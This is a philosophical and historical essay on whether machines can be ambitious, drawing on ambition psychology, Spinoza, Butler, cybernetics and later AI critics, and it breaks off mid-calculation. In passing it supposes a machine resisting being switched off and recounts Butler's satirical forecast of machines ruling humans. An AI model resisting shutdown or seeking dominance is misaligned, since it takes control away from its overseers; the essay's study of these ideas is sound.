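# Whether machines can develop ambition, and whether ambition belongs only to living things

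## What ambition is and what the question asks

Ambition is a lasting, general striving for success, usually accompanied by a wish for rank. People differ greatly in how ambitious they are. Writers have asked since the nineteenth century whether machines could be ambitious too, and the question has become more practical now that computer systems carry out long tasks with little supervision. Some hold that ambition is organic, meaning that only living things can have it, because of how they evolved, what they need or what they feel. Others hold that ambition is a way of organising goals and behaviour, and that anything organised that way would have it, whatever it is made of. Both "ambition" and "organic" have more than one meaning, and the answer depends on which meanings are used.

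The psychiatrist Neel Burton explains in *The Psychology and Philosophy of Ambition* that the Latin *ambitio* meant going around to canvass for votes and, by extension, striving for honour and advancement. For a long time the word was mostly a term of blame. Pettigrove's *Ambitions* (2007) reports that Machiavelli, Harrington, Locke and Rousseau each counted ambition among the greatest threats to political security, but that philosophers have seldom given it more than a few paragraphs of analysis. Modern speakers often mean it as praise, and *Notes on Ambition*, a forum essay on the virtues, warns readers of older texts about the change. Whether ambition is a virtue or a vice has no bearing on whether a machine could have it, so a definition for this question can leave out praise and blame.

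### How psychologists define and measure ambition

In *On the Value of Aiming High* (2012), the organisational psychologists Timothy Judge and John Kammeyer-Mueller defined ambition as "the persistent and generalized striving for success, attainment, and accomplishment", a definition that later work has adopted. Striving is persistent if it continues after both setbacks and successes. It is generalized if the person pursues success itself, in whatever field, rather than one particular goal.

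They separated ambition from several related concepts. An aspiration has a specific target, such as a law degree, and ends when the person earns it. The achievement motive is a wish to do a thing well for its own sake, as when a cabinetmaker planes the underside of a drawer that nobody will see. An ambitious person wants what skill may bring and may be content to get it by other means. The need for power is a wish to influence or control other people, whereas an ambitious novelist may want no authority over anyone.

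*Notes on Ambition* reports that the philosopher Agnes Callard uses "aspiration" in another sense. For her, ambitious people pursue things whose value they already take as settled, such as money, power or fame, while aspiring people try to acquire values they do not yet have, for example by learning to love jazz. On this account, ambition would require less of a machine than aspiration, because a fixed measure of success would be enough and the machine would not have to revise what it values.

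Judge and Kammeyer-Mueller studied ambition using records of 717 people over seven decades. The records come from a study that the psychologist Lewis Terman began in the 1920s, of Californian schoolchildren who had scored very high on intelligence tests. He and his successors followed the participants into old age. Judge and Kammeyer-Mueller measured ambition by combining four questions, which Hirschi and Spurk (2021) list in *Striving for success*: whether the person had a definite purpose in life, what they regarded as their most serious faults, what they regarded as their best qualities, and how far ambition, drive and willingness to work for success characterised them.

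The two researchers found ambition to be what they call a middle-level trait, one that lies between a person's basic make-up and the course of their career. General mental ability, conscientiousness, extraversion, neuroticism (a proneness to worry and low mood) and the prestige of the parents' occupations all predicted ambition. Ambition in turn predicted more education, more prestigious work and a higher income, but had no significant effect on how long people lived. More able people in this group tended to be more ambitious, but ability and ambition were separate variables, so the human data do not justify inferring that a more capable machine must be more ambitious. The sample was also narrow, consisting of gifted children from one American state, born early in the twentieth century. Hirschi and Spurk object that such improvised questions never went through the checks that a psychological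 scale needs.

Hirschi and Spurk set out to supply a proper scale for ambition, but their larger complaint was that researchers had used the word for quite different things. One earlier study asked people how many levels they wanted to move up from their present position. Another used a 28-item scale that included self-confidence and the enjoyment of talking in front of groups. A meta-analysis had found no significant correlation between ambition and salary, and the mixture of measures may well be the reason.

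Hirschi and Spurk began with 36 candidate statements and dropped those about a particular task, a related trait or merely getting promoted. Seven experts rated all 36 and found that the remaining 18 fit the definition clearly better than those dropped. After testing the 18 on 1,074 students and 469 employed graduates of a German university, Hirschi and Spurk kept five. Respondents mark, from 1 to 5, how far they agree that they are ambitious, that they strive for success, that they have challenging goals, and that outstanding results and great accomplishments matter very much to them. The answers are highly consistent with one another, with a Cronbach's alpha (a measure of internal consistency with a maximum of 1) between 0.84 and 0.90 in four samples.

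Among 301 German respondents, the new ambition scale correlated at only 0.18 with the old question about moving up levels, so wanting a promotion is a poor guide to general ambition. Among 547 employees aged 25 to 34, the scale correlated at 0.62 with achievement striving and at 0.53 with competitiveness. When 394 of these employees answered again six months later, their ambition scores correlated at 0.68 with their earlier ones, which suggests ambition is about as stable as other personality traits. The more ambitious employees also reported higher salaries, more promotions and more satisfaction with their careers.

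These links remained after Hirschi and Spurk controlled for achievement striving, competitiveness and concern with the future, but they were small. Ambition accounted for a further 1.2% of the variation in salary, 1.5% in promotions and 2.6% in career satisfaction. The figure for promotions covers the respondents' whole careers, and most of those promotions presumably came before the first questionnaire, so they may have raised ambition as much as they resulted from it.

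### Four components

Pettigrove, whom Hirschi and Spurk quote, defines ambition more briefly as "a yearning desire to rise that is committedly pursued". This adds a feeling ("yearning") and a direction ("rise"), both absent from the psychologists' wording. He also holds that the objects of ambition are usually scarce, hard to attain and open-ended. Success, for example, is open-ended because a person can always pursue more of it, even after obtaining a particular promotion.

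Between them these accounts contain four components, and a thing could have some of them without the others:

1. Goal-directed behaviour, which is behaviour that adjusts to circumstances so as to bring about a particular result. A program that sends out the same thousand letters every morning, whatever comes of them, does not have it. A program that changes the letters when sales fall does.
2. Goals of one's own, meaning goals that a system has or forms for itself, as opposed to goals that a designer or user sets for it.
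3. Persistence and generality. The striving extends over many kinds of success and does not stop when one target is reached; success raises the target.
4. Concern with rank, or with where one stands in relation to others.

Goals of one's own are the hardest of these to define. Everyone's goals have outside causes, so the phrase cannot mean goals without them. Even in the Terman group, parents' occupations helped to predict their children's ambition. In *What Virtue Adds to Value*, Pettigrove (2022) describes how people's projects ordinarily arise from their abilities, their opportunities and what happens to capture their interest. His example is Joan, a student who is captivated by the legend of King Arthur and goes on to spend thirty years as a scholar of medieval Welsh literature. She could arguably have done something worthier, but Pettigrove sees nothing wrong with her choice, and nobody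 would say that the project was any less hers.

If he is right, a person can own a goal without having invented it from nothing or judged it the best one available. That would defeat the argument that a machine's goals cannot be its own because their causes lie outside it. But it does little to show that machines can own goals, because a program can easily be given abilities and opportunities, while it is doubtful whether it can have interest. Much of the dispute over whether programs can have motives, or language models can have desires, is about what a machine would need in order to have any interest.

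Writers disagree about whether ambition requires a concern with rank. Burton holds that to be ambitious is to achieve chiefly in order to stand out from others, and that it would make little or no sense for the last person on earth to be ambitious. Hirschi and Spurk argue that competitive people get what they want by beating others, even when the prize is worth little, whereas ambitious people want the valuable thing and need not compare themselves with anyone. Their correlation of 0.53 between the two traits fits this reasonably well, since it means that the traits share a little over a quarter of their variation. *Notes on Ambition* gives the plainest counterexample to Burton's view: someone who resolves to cure cancer or end world hunger may count as ambitious without wanting any personal honour.

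Burton's condition is probably too strict. But rank is hard to exclude, because the things that ambitious people want are scarce. Two politicians who care only about carrying out their programmes, and not about glory, will still compete if each programme requires the presidency. So rank can be something a person wants or a by-product of wanting what few can have. It seems best to treat it as a usual part of ambition rather than a condition of it. Why rank matters so much to human beings is a question for biology.

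### A sales program that raises its own target

Suppose a program sells a company's goods by email. Its first target is 100 sales a month, and each time it meets a target it raises the next one by 10%, to 110 and then to 121. The target passes 250 after the tenth success and 1,000 after the twenty-fifth. The program also tries different offers and sends more of whichever sells best.

The program has goal-directed behaviour, since it changes its offers according to what brings in sales. It is also persistent, because its target keeps moving and success does not end the effort. In this it resembles Burton's truly ambitious person, who has a new goal as soon as the last is achieved. But the program lacks generality. It works only at selling these goods by email, and would not respond to a chance to cut costs or win a design prize.

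The goal is also not its own. A person chose sales as the measure and 10% as the step, and the target of 121 follows from those choices by arithmetic, even though nobody typed it in. Concern with rank is missing too, since a rival with 500 sales a month would not change the target.

Rank is the easiest of the missing components to supply, at least in outward form. The programmer only has to set the target at 10% above the best rival's sales, so if that rival sells 130, the target is 143. The program's behaviour now depends on its standing among competitors, but it would be odd to call it ambitious for that reason. Either concern with rank takes more than a comparison inside a formula, or the components still missing matter more than rank does.

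The five-statement questionnaire would not help decide the matter, because a programmer could simply make a machine print "strongly agree" five times. People's answers are informative because they correlate with other things, such as competitiveness and salary. Anyone who gave the questionnaire to a machine would have to show that its answers also correlate with something.

The sales program follows a rule that a person wrote out in full. Many of the systems in the present debate were trained instead. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions, some of which bring a numerical reward, and training makes the rewarded actions more likely. An engineer could build an email seller this way, giving a reward of 1 for every sale and leaving the system to discover which offers work. Nobody would have written the rule it ends up following, and it might be hard to work out that rule from the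 finished system.

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers. Engineers first train it to predict human text, then train it further to answer and act. Human text often expresses ambition, from job applications to *Macbeth*, so a language model can talk fluently about ambition whether or not it has any. An agent is a system that chooses actions over many steps. The word now often refers to a language model with a task and tools, such as a web browser or a way to run code.

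The conclusion about the sales program no longer applies automatically to such systems. An agent that can write software, plan a budget and draft a speech can do more kinds of work than the email seller, though having many abilities does not by itself amount to a general striving for success. Training may also produce a tendency that no designer chose. Whether such a tendency would be the system's own goal is debatable, unlike the status of the number 121.

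### Three claims in "ambition is organic"

The statement that ambition is organic can express at least three claims, and it is easy to slide from one to another:

- The origin claim: ambition arose by natural selection.
- The body claim: only something with a living body, which has needs and can die, can be ambitious.
- The feeling claim: only something that can feel can be ambitious.

The origin claim is about how the ambition now in the world arose. The body claim and the feeling claim are much stronger, because they rule out the possibility of ambition in anything that lacks a living body or feeling, respectively, however it came to exist.

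The origin claim can be true while both of the others are false, so it does not entail either of them. In one consistent scenario, natural selection gave rise to human ambition by producing an arrangement in the brain through which people form goals, raise them after each success and keep track of how their neighbours are doing. If ambition is nothing more than this arrangement, and engineers reproduce it in a machine that has no needs and feels nothing, then the machine is ambitious without a living body or feeling. Flight is an actual case of the same kind, since wings arose by natural selection in insects, birds and bats, and aeroplanes fly without being alive.

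This does not show that machines can be ambitious. Defenders of the body claim and the feeling claim will say that ambition involves more than the arrangement, and they may be right. But they need a reason other than evidence about evolution, however good that evidence is.

A defender of the organic view might instead strengthen the origin claim and hold that nothing counts as ambition unless natural selection produced it, much as nothing counts as a Roman coin unless a Roman mint struck it. This would settle the question by definition. A machine could still strive, raise its targets and compete for standing in every way that an ambitious person does, and people would only need another word for it. Programmers can also copy programs with random variations and keep the ones that do best, so the defender would have to explain why this kind of selection does not count.

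The body claim and the feeling claim are also independent of each other. A bacterium has a living body with needs, but few people would credit it with feelings. Someone may also hold that a machine could come to feel without being alive. The definitions also differ on the feeling claim, since Pettigrove's "yearning" tends to support it, while Judge and Kammeyer-Mueller's "striving" is compatible with either view.

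There is a little evidence about the role of feeling in human ambition. Hirschi and Spurk found that more ambitious people tended to be more satisfied with their careers six months later (a correlation of 0.32), although an older study that measured only the wish to move up had found a negative relation. Hirschi and Spurk's result counts against the idea that dissatisfaction keeps ambitious people striving, which might be suggested by Burton's claim that highly ambitious people live with almost constant dissatisfaction or frustration. But a career questionnaire is a crude measure of such dissatisfaction, since someone can judge her career a success and still be restless. The result also leaves open whether ambition requires some other feeling, such as pleasure in getting ahead.

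A defender of the organic view can give three reasons why the sales program is not ambitious. It has no evolutionary history of its own, no living body and, as far as anyone can tell, no feelings. One can also explain its lack of ambition by the four components, without mentioning life, because somebody else set its goal and the goal is narrow. A machine with all four components but neither life nor feeling would divide the two sides. Defenders of the body claim or the feeling claim have to say either that nobody could build such a machine or that its striving would still not be ambition.

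## Striving and purpose in machines, from Spinoza to cybernetics (1677–1966)

The idea that things other than animals and people might strive is much older than computers. In *Ethics*, published in 1677, the year he died, Spinoza held that every thing strives, as far as it can, to go on existing. He reasoned that nothing in a thing's own nature could destroy it, so destruction always comes from outside, and a thing opposes whatever would destroy it simply by being what it is. He applied this to people too, and complained that most writers on the emotions treat man as "a kingdom within a kingdom", outside the laws that the rest of nature follows. On his account, human desire is the same striving that a stone has, together with consciousness of it.

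Striving in Spinoza's sense is too common to settle anything about ambition. A stone persists without adjusting to anything, so it lacks even goal-directed behaviour. Spinoza also does not clearly support the claim that lifeless matter strives, because he believed that all things are animate to some degree.

Spinoza meant something much narrower by ambition. Van Cauter and Schliesser (2025), in *Ambition*, an entry in a lexicon of Spinoza's philosophy, trace it to a wish he attributed to everyone, that others should love what we love and hate what we hate. This wish becomes morality in someone who lives by reason, and ambition, an "excessive desire for esteem", in someone who does not. Van Cauter and Schliesser think his model case is the demagogue, who will injure himself or others to please a crowd. Two people cannot both have the status the demagogue wants, so when he seeks applause he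 is also trying to keep that status from others.

Ambition in this sense requires other people and some idea of what they admire. A machine that resisted being switched off would show at most the striving that Spinoza attributed to all things, and it might have no interest in anyone's esteem.

### Butler's supreme and contented machines

Samuel Butler, later known as a novelist, was farming sheep in New Zealand when he read Darwin's *Origin of Species*. In a dialogue of 1862, reprinted in his *Canterbury Pieces* (1914), one speaker describes nature as a perpetual war in which each creature is "striving selfishly for its own advantage". Six months later, Butler applied the theory to machinery in *Darwin Among the Machines* (June 1863), a letter to a Christchurch newspaper. He described a "mechanical kingdom" that had developed from the lever much as animals had developed from simpler forms.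 People were giving machines more self-regulating power every day, he argued, and this power would be to machines what intellect had been to the human race. He predicted that machines would eventually rule man as man now rules the horse and the dog. Yet he wrote that they would know no jealousy, avarice or regret, and that "ambition will never torture them".

In this early forecast of machine supremacy, Butler's machines rise without ambition. People find them useful, build more of them and spend their working lives tending them, until neither side can do without the other. If that is possible, we could not infer ambition from a machine's dominance, or rely on its lack of ambition to keep people in charge.

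Butler treats machines as living things but still denies them ambition. He calls them "glorious animals" that feed, fall ill and die, but human attendants see to all of this, so the machines never go without what they need. He also says that usefulness to man has shaped machines as natural selection shaped plants and animals. The watch may one day drive the clock to extinction, but only because people prefer watches. Butler does not connect this history with the machines' calm, but it would help explain it, since a machine in his account gains nothing by striving for itself.

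The letter is satire and ends by calling for the destruction of every machine, so it is not evidence of what machines will be like. The word "torture" also leaves some doubt about whether he thought machines would have no ambition or would only be spared its pains.

Butler returned to the subject in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), in chapters called "The Book of the Machines", presented as coming from a treatise written in an imaginary country. In the letter, dependence on people had limited the machines, which could not even reproduce without human help. "The Book of the Machines" gives that limit less weight, arguing that red clover cannot reproduce without the bumble-bee, yet nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. It also argues that a steam engine needs fuel and air as a man needs food and air, and that the man who stokes it is serving its needs, whether or not he sees it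 that way. These comparisons weaken one reason for refusing to call machines alive, but they do little to show that machines could have ambition, since clover is alive and has no ambition.

### Purpose as the correction of error

Engineers were already familiar with the self-regulating power that Butler wrote about. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a history of such devices, begins with a water clock of the third century BC and describes the governor that James Watt invented for the steam engine in 1788. The governor keeps the engine at a steady speed without supervision. Two metal balls spin on either side of a shaft. When the engine speeds up, they fly outwards and reduce the flow of steam, and when it slows down, they sink and increase it.

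By 1917, philosophers were already discussing whether devices such as thermostats and governors show what purpose is, and R. B. Perry used both as examples that year. The best-known version of this discussion began in the Second World War, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. According to Pickering in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project failed but led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing the gap between how things are and how they should be. Wiener and Bigelow wrote a paper with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth that helped to found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

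In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) looked only at what goes into a thing and what comes out, not at what it is made of. They defined behaviour as any change in a thing relative to its surroundings, and counted it as active if the thing itself supplies the energy. A thrown ball does not, so its flight is not active behaviour. They called active behaviour purposeful if one can interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the thing reaches a definite correlation, in space or time, with another object or event.

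Rosenblueth and colleagues then singled out purposeful behaviour that works by negative feedback, in which the remaining distance from the goal controls what the thing does next. A clock does not qualify because it moves towards no final condition, even though its designer had a purpose and its movements are orderly. They called machines such as a torpedo that steers by signals from its target intrinsically purposeful. They saw no conflict with determinism, because the present distance from the goal, not a future event, causes the correction.

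A household thermostat works in the same way. Suppose someone sets it to 20°C when the room is at 17°C:

error = set point − room temperature = 20 − 17 = 3

The heater runs while the error is above zero. If it warms the room by 1°C every ten minutes, the error falls from 3 to 0 in thirty minutes and the heater goes off. If someone then opens a window and the room falls to 18°C, the error is 2 and the heater starts again. If the sun warms the room to 22°C, the error is −2 and the heater stays off.

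Corrections that are too strong can increase the error, because each one overshoots by more than the last. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. When such a patient carries a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. From this they suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. They also noted that a cat runs to where the mouse is going to be, which requires prediction, and that people may be capable of more complex predictions than other mammals. But they had so far found no difference in kind between the behaviour of organisms and that of machines.

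A thermostat set to 20°C does not raise its own target to 21°C. It stops once the room reaches 20°C and starts again only when the temperature changes, whereas an ambitious person who succeeds aims higher. To reproduce that, an engineer would have to add positive feedback, which amplifies a change instead of correcting it. The usual example is a microphone that picks up sound from its own loudspeaker and feeds it back until it grows into a howl. A thermostat with positive feedback could raise its set point by one degree whenever the room reached it. Negative feedback would bring the room to 20°C, the set point would move to 21°C, and the cycle would repeat until the heater reached its limit. The sales program is built in the same way. Two ordinary kinds of feedback are therefore enough to produce a rising target, which looks like the most distinctive feature of ambition.

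In the late 1940s, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a machine that could change its own connections. His homeostat had four linked electrical units, each with a needle that currents from the others could deflect. While every needle stayed within set limits, the connections stayed the same. When a needle went beyond its limits, a switch in that unit stepped through new settings until the needles came to rest. Ashby could reverse a connection or tie two needles together, and the machine would still reach a stable arrangement. An ordinary thermostat can't change its own connections, so if they were reversed, it would keep heating a hot room.

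The homeostat therefore found its own means to an end, which a thermostat cannot do, but Ashby chose that end when he set the limits. Once its needles had settled, the homeostat did nothing until the next disturbance, so it was then even further from ambition than the thermostat with the rising set point.

### Whether the definition admits too much

The philosopher Richard Taylor thought the 1943 definitions were far too broad. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he pointed out that by these definitions even a static object shows "behaviour" if the things around it move. "Correlation" was no stricter, since it ordinarily means only that two things are mutually related. He also doubted that anyone could say which outcome of an inanimate process was its goal without tacitly bringing in a human purpose.

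Read literally, the definition seems to make a cooling cup of coffee a purposeful object whose goal is to reach room temperature. Coffee at 60°C in a room at 20°C cools quickly at first and then more slowly, because the rate of cooling is roughly proportional to the difference in temperature, which shrinks from 40 degrees towards zero. The coffee supplies the heat, it approaches a final condition in which its temperature matches the room's, and the remaining difference controls how fast it cools.

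The definition can be repaired by requiring a purposeful thing to hold to its goal when conditions change, and to use energy to do so. If the room cools to 15°C, the coffee cools too and fails the test, while the thermostat passes because it switches on the heater and brings the room back to 20°C. The cistern of a flush toilet, in which a float shuts the valve when the water reaches the right level, also passes if we are not too strict about where the energy comes from. The repair will not satisfy some people, who object to calling even one cistern purposeful.

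Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in October 1950 with *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, remarking that Taylor seemed to object to nearly everything in their earlier paper. Their reply, as quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*, describes a car following a man along a road, clearly in order to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls were guiding it instead of a driver.

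The two cases differ very little for the man on the road, who would be wise to predict the car's movements in the same way in both. Taylor answered that the reply had removed some difficulties and left the fundamental ones. He also remarked that people do not need to watch their own behaviour to find out what their purposes are. The driver knows what he intends before the car moves, and would have intended it even if the engine had failed to start. An account of purpose based on observed behaviour has trouble with purposes that never lead to behaviour. Ambition often involves such purposes, as when someone wants high office for twenty years before there is a vacancy.

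### Serving a purpose and having one

The philosopher Hans Jonas made a different objection in a 1953 essay, which he included in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). He argued that an animal acts because it needs something, and that feedback loops leave this out even if animals and guided missiles share them. *Naturalized Teleology* (Sachs, 2022) sets out the argument. When a human pilot steers a torpedo, the purpose is the pilot's and the torpedo is an instrument. If the pilot is replaced by a regulator that connects sensors to steering gear, the regulator has no purpose of its own, because it is another mechanical part, as unable as the rest of the torpedo to hold off its own decay. Jonas thought the purpose does not pass to the torpedo as a whole either, since the torpedo is still a means to something that a person considers worthwhile.

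An organism, by contrast, must keep drawing on its surroundings to stay distinct from them, and it ceases to exist if it stops acting. Jonas called this condition "needful freedom".

Jonas and the cyberneticists used different tests for whether a thing has a purpose of its own. Rosenblueth and colleagues required only that the goal steer the thing's movements. Jonas also required that something be at stake for the thing itself. A thermostat is no better off in a room at 20°C than in one at 5°C, and a torpedo is destroyed when it hits its target. The cyberneticists had deliberately left this question out. *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, an early paper in the field, treats energy as irrelevant because information is what travels round the circuit. Jonas thought an organism has needs precisely because it depends on outside supplies.

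This is a good argument against the torpedo and the thermostat. To extend it to all machines, Jonas must also show that no machine could have needs, and his grounds for that are weaker. It is not enough that machines are instruments, since a plough horse serves the farmer's purposes and still has some of its own, such as eating. Nor is it enough that the regulator is only a part with no purposes, since the same is true of a protein molecule in the horse.

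Jonas's deeper reason was that mechanical explanation leaves out need, even in animals. He argued that an observer who knew all the laws of physics and nothing else would see matter passing through temporary arrangements, and would never notice that some of these were organisms acting for their own sake. People do notice, he held, because "life can only be known by life", and they know from their own experience what need is.

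But if physics cannot reveal a horse's purposes, then a purely physical description of a machine cannot show that the machine has none. The argument also concerns how people recognise need, and a machine might have needs that nobody could recognise. It gives a reason to be unsure whether unfamiliar machines have purposes, but it does not prove that they lack them.

Sachs accepts Jonas's criticism of cybernetics but rejects his view that need is beyond scientific explanation. A torpedo's feedback loop corrects its course but does nothing to maintain the torpedo. In an organism, he argues, the parts keep one another going and together maintain the whole, which is close to what biologists call autopoiesis. If this kind of organisation accounts for need, Jonas has shown that the feedback machines of his day lacked purposes of their own, but he has not settled whether a machine organised differently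 could have them.

Such a machine would still be far from ambitious. Butler's machines had needs but no ambition, because their attendants supplied everything. Even a thing that has to meet its own needs may want nothing beyond them. A maple tree, for example, has all the needful freedom that Jonas asked for but does not strive for success.

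## Whether a computer program can have motives (1963–2009)

By the early 1960s, computers could prove theorems and play chess, so people began to compare machines with human thought as well as human movement. The psychologist Ulric Neisser found the comparison misleading. In *The Imitation of Man by Machine*, published in *Science* in January 1963, he named three features of human thought that no existing or planned program had. Human thinking is part of a cumulative process of growth. It begins closely tied to emotions and feelings and never fully separates from them. Almost all human activity, including thinking, serves several motives at once.

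A theorem-proving program searches for a proof and stops when it finds one. A student working on the same theorem may also hope to please her teacher, outdo a classmate and finish before lunch. Ambition is usually mixed with other motives in this way, because people who pursue success are usually pursuing some particular thing too.

Neisser did not think the missing features mattered for technical work. *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, by the historian Sungook Hong (2004), quotes Neisser's remark that computer intelligence is "shallowly motivated". Neisser thought this defect would become serious if computers made social decisions. Hong writes that during the 1960s, as machines seemed to take over reasoning, many writers began to look to feeling instead for what is essentially human.

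### How one processor can serve many needs

Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who helped found artificial intelligence, agreed that Neisser had described existing programs correctly. In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967), he tried to show how a program could have emotion and many motives, and left growth for another paper. He was writing about human behaviour, not the capabilities of computers, but he explained human motives by mechanisms that a programmer could write. His account therefore also suggests how a program might come to have motives.

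Simon assumed that the brain is a serial processor, which does only a few things at a time, and that a hierarchy of goals directs it. For example, to reach the 1400 block, a person walks a block, crosses an intersection and repeats this until he arrives. Walking a block is in turn made up of left and right steps. Each action serves the goal above it, which is why programs organised in this way seem so single-minded.

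Simon's first mechanism is a set of rules for ending work on a goal. Without them, the first goal would occupy the processor forever. A search can end because it has succeeded, as when a chess player finds checkmate. It can end because the result is good enough, which Simon called satisficing, as when the player finds a move that wins at least a pawn. It can end through impatience, when time has run out and the search settles for the best option so far, or through discouragement, when a set of methods has failed.

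Once goals can end, other goals can wait in a queue. This works if meeting the needs takes a small part of the time available and each need becomes noticeable early enough. A single goal can also include many criteria. Simon's example is a gentleman who satisfies his hunger by eating legally obtained, properly cooked roast beef with a knife and fork while wearing a dinner jacket. Chess programs already considered the safety of their pieces, control of the centre and the opponent's freedom to move. Simon concluded that programs seemed single-minded largely because their programmers had given them oversimplified criteria.

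A queue is too slow for emergencies, so Simon added a second mechanism, interruption. Part of the system keeps watch for sudden noises, falling reserves of food or water, and alarming memories, and it can suspend whatever else is going on. For hunger and thirst, Simon proposed a drive that rises with the hours of deprivation and interrupts other activity when it reaches a threshold. Suppose an animal can survive 12 hours without water, needs up to 2 hours to find some, and has other tasks that last up to 3 hours each:

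latest hour for thirst to join a queue = 12 − 2 − 3 = 7

latest hour for thirst to interrupt = 12 − 2 = 10

An animal that handles its needs in a queue must start to feel thirsty by the seventh hour, in case it has just begun a long task, while one that can interrupt a task can wait until the tenth.

Simon thought that emotion does this interrupting. His theory explains why practice makes people calmer. A novice cyclist keeps breaking off a conversation to attend to the road, whereas a skilled one can ride and talk at the same time. It also explains why people feel so much emotion when dealing with others, who are the most active and unpredictable part of their surroundings.

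Simon's account answers Neisser's point about multiple motives well, but it only partly answers his point about emotion. Simon distinguished three effects of an interrupting event: a change of goals, bodily arousal and a feeling. He focused on the first and largely ignored the other two. His interruption mechanism could serve part of the function of fear in a program that might still feel nothing. Anyone who thinks that ambition requires feeling could accept Simon's whole account without changing their mind.

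### Whether "good enough" rules out ambition

A system built to stop at "good enough" could still be ambitious, because a system with no stopping rules would achieve very little. A chess player who insisted on finding the best possible move would run out of time in most games. An ambitious politician accepts an adequate leaflet so that she can get on with the campaign.

A satisficing system's ambition depends on how its standard changes after the system has met it. One of Simon's examples of satisficing is a search for an action that yields at least *k* dollars of profit. If a further rule raises *k* after each success, as in the sales program, the system accepts "good enough" every time but still aims higher over the years.

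Simon's other mechanisms could supply persistence. A system that becomes discouraged after thirty failed methods will keep trying longer than one that gives up after three. An engineer could also add a drive that grows with the time since the last success, as hunger grows with the time since the last meal. The system would then start striving again after each success, interrupting its other work.

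Generality is harder to supply. The number *k* measures profit, but the engineer would need a measure by which a profit, a literary prize and an election victory all count as success. People recognise success in very different fields, but often by noticing what others admire, and a machine that did the same would need some understanding of rank.

### Programs that do not care

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that Simon had misunderstood what emotions do. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that emotions and concerns accompany and guide thinking throughout, rather than just interrupting it.

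Dreyfus discussed a remark by Satosi Watanabe, a researcher in pattern recognition, that a man has values while a machine has objectives. Watanabe meant that once somebody has set an objective, a machine can pursue it as well as a person can, but can never reach the source of the objective's worth. Dreyfus agreed that there was a difference but thought Watanabe had not explained it, since values might simply be vague objectives.

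As he explains it, an objective is an entry in a table that a program consults at intervals to measure its progress. A concern, by contrast, affects what a person notices in the first place. Someone who longs to become a partner in her law firm will hear a colleague's remark about retirement as news of a vacancy, without checking it against a list of goals.

Dreyfus also argued that people do not begin with definite needs. They feel restless, try things, and learn what they were missing when something satisfies them. A man who falls in love did not need that particular woman beforehand, but afterwards he sees himself as having needed her all along. A program with a fixed table of needs cannot make this kind of discovery, because the table already determines what would satisfy it.

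Some careers do begin this way, as when a person drifts for years before finding that she wants to run a theatre. But Agnes Callard calls coming to hold new values aspiration, and distinguishes it from ambition, which needs only a settled measure of success. Dreyfus's argument might therefore show that such a program cannot aspire, but it would leave open whether the program can be ambitious.

Dreyfus also held that recognising speech is a bodily skill, and thought further progress towards a dictating machine unlikely. Computers without bodies now routinely transcribe speech. This does not refute his account of needs, but it is a reason to distrust arguments that infer what any machine would require from how people do something. Dreyfus saw no reason in principle, however, why people could not build an artificial agent with a body, if its components were sufficiently like a human being's.

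Another philosopher, John Haugeland, made the complaint more bluntly in *Understanding Natural Language* (1979), writing that computers "don't give a damn". According to Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI*, his reasoning begins with stories that make sense only to someone with a sense of self, which events can enlarge or diminish.

In one story, Ralph asks his new friend Lucifer why anyone so brilliant and beautiful got kicked out of heaven. Lucifer proposes a game in which he sits on a rock while Ralph keeps praising him. After a few hours Ralph gets bored and suggests they take turns. "That's all I said," Lucifer sighs. The joke is partly that Lucifer passes off a monstrous betrayal as a small social slip. Haugeland thought readers understand it because they have felt guilt and know the temptation to make a fault look smaller.

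The story is also about rank, and it helps explain why the sales program did not become ambitious when its programmer made it compare itself with a rival. Falling behind changed a number in the program but could not lower the program's opinion of itself, because it had no such opinion. Hong reports that Jacob Bronowski had made a similar point in 1965. Bronowski allowed that a computer might avoid an action because it had hit someone last time, since physics can predict a blow, but he thought only a human being could avoid an action because it had embarrassed someone.

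Haugeland offered such stories as a test of whether a machine understands language. Language models can now explain and translate jokes of this kind, and it seems more likely that doing so does not require a sense of self than that the models have one. A defender of Haugeland can fairly reply that explaining embarrassment is different from being able to suffer it. But if so, we cannot tell from ordinary conversation whether a machine cares about anything, a question the philosopher Margaret Boden returned to in a later lecture.

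### Wants as a way of predicting behaviour

The computer scientist John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, accepted talk of machines' motives much more readily. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) argued that saying a machine wants something is legitimate when the statement expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps people understand, predict or repair the machine. He did not require a machine to have a complete mind before ascribing any part of one to it, and was willing to ascribe beliefs even to a thermostat.

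McCarthy considered the objection that anyone with a full listing of a program could work out what it will do without mentioning wants. He replied that people usually cannot observe the program's state at a given moment, and that simulating the program may be a billion times too slow. A description in terms of goals may also support general statements that no finite number of simulations could establish. Such a description is often close to what the designer had in mind, which makes faults easier to find.

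The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting things the intentional stance. The observer treats the thing as having beliefs and goals, and works out what would be rational for it to do. Dennett contrasted this with the physical stance, in which the observer predicts what a thing will do from what it is made of and the laws of physics, and the design stance, in which the observer relies on what the parts are for and assumes that they work.

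A person playing chess against a computer cannot calculate its moves from its circuits, and rarely knows its program. But she can assume that it knows the rules and wants to win, so she should expect to lose her queen if she leaves it undefended.

The word "wants" carries information here, because different wants predict different moves. Suppose the program can choose a safe line that is certain to end in a draw, or a risky line that it will win six times in ten and otherwise lose. Count a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0:

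safe line = 0.5

risky line = (0.6 × 1) + (0.4 × 0) = 0.6

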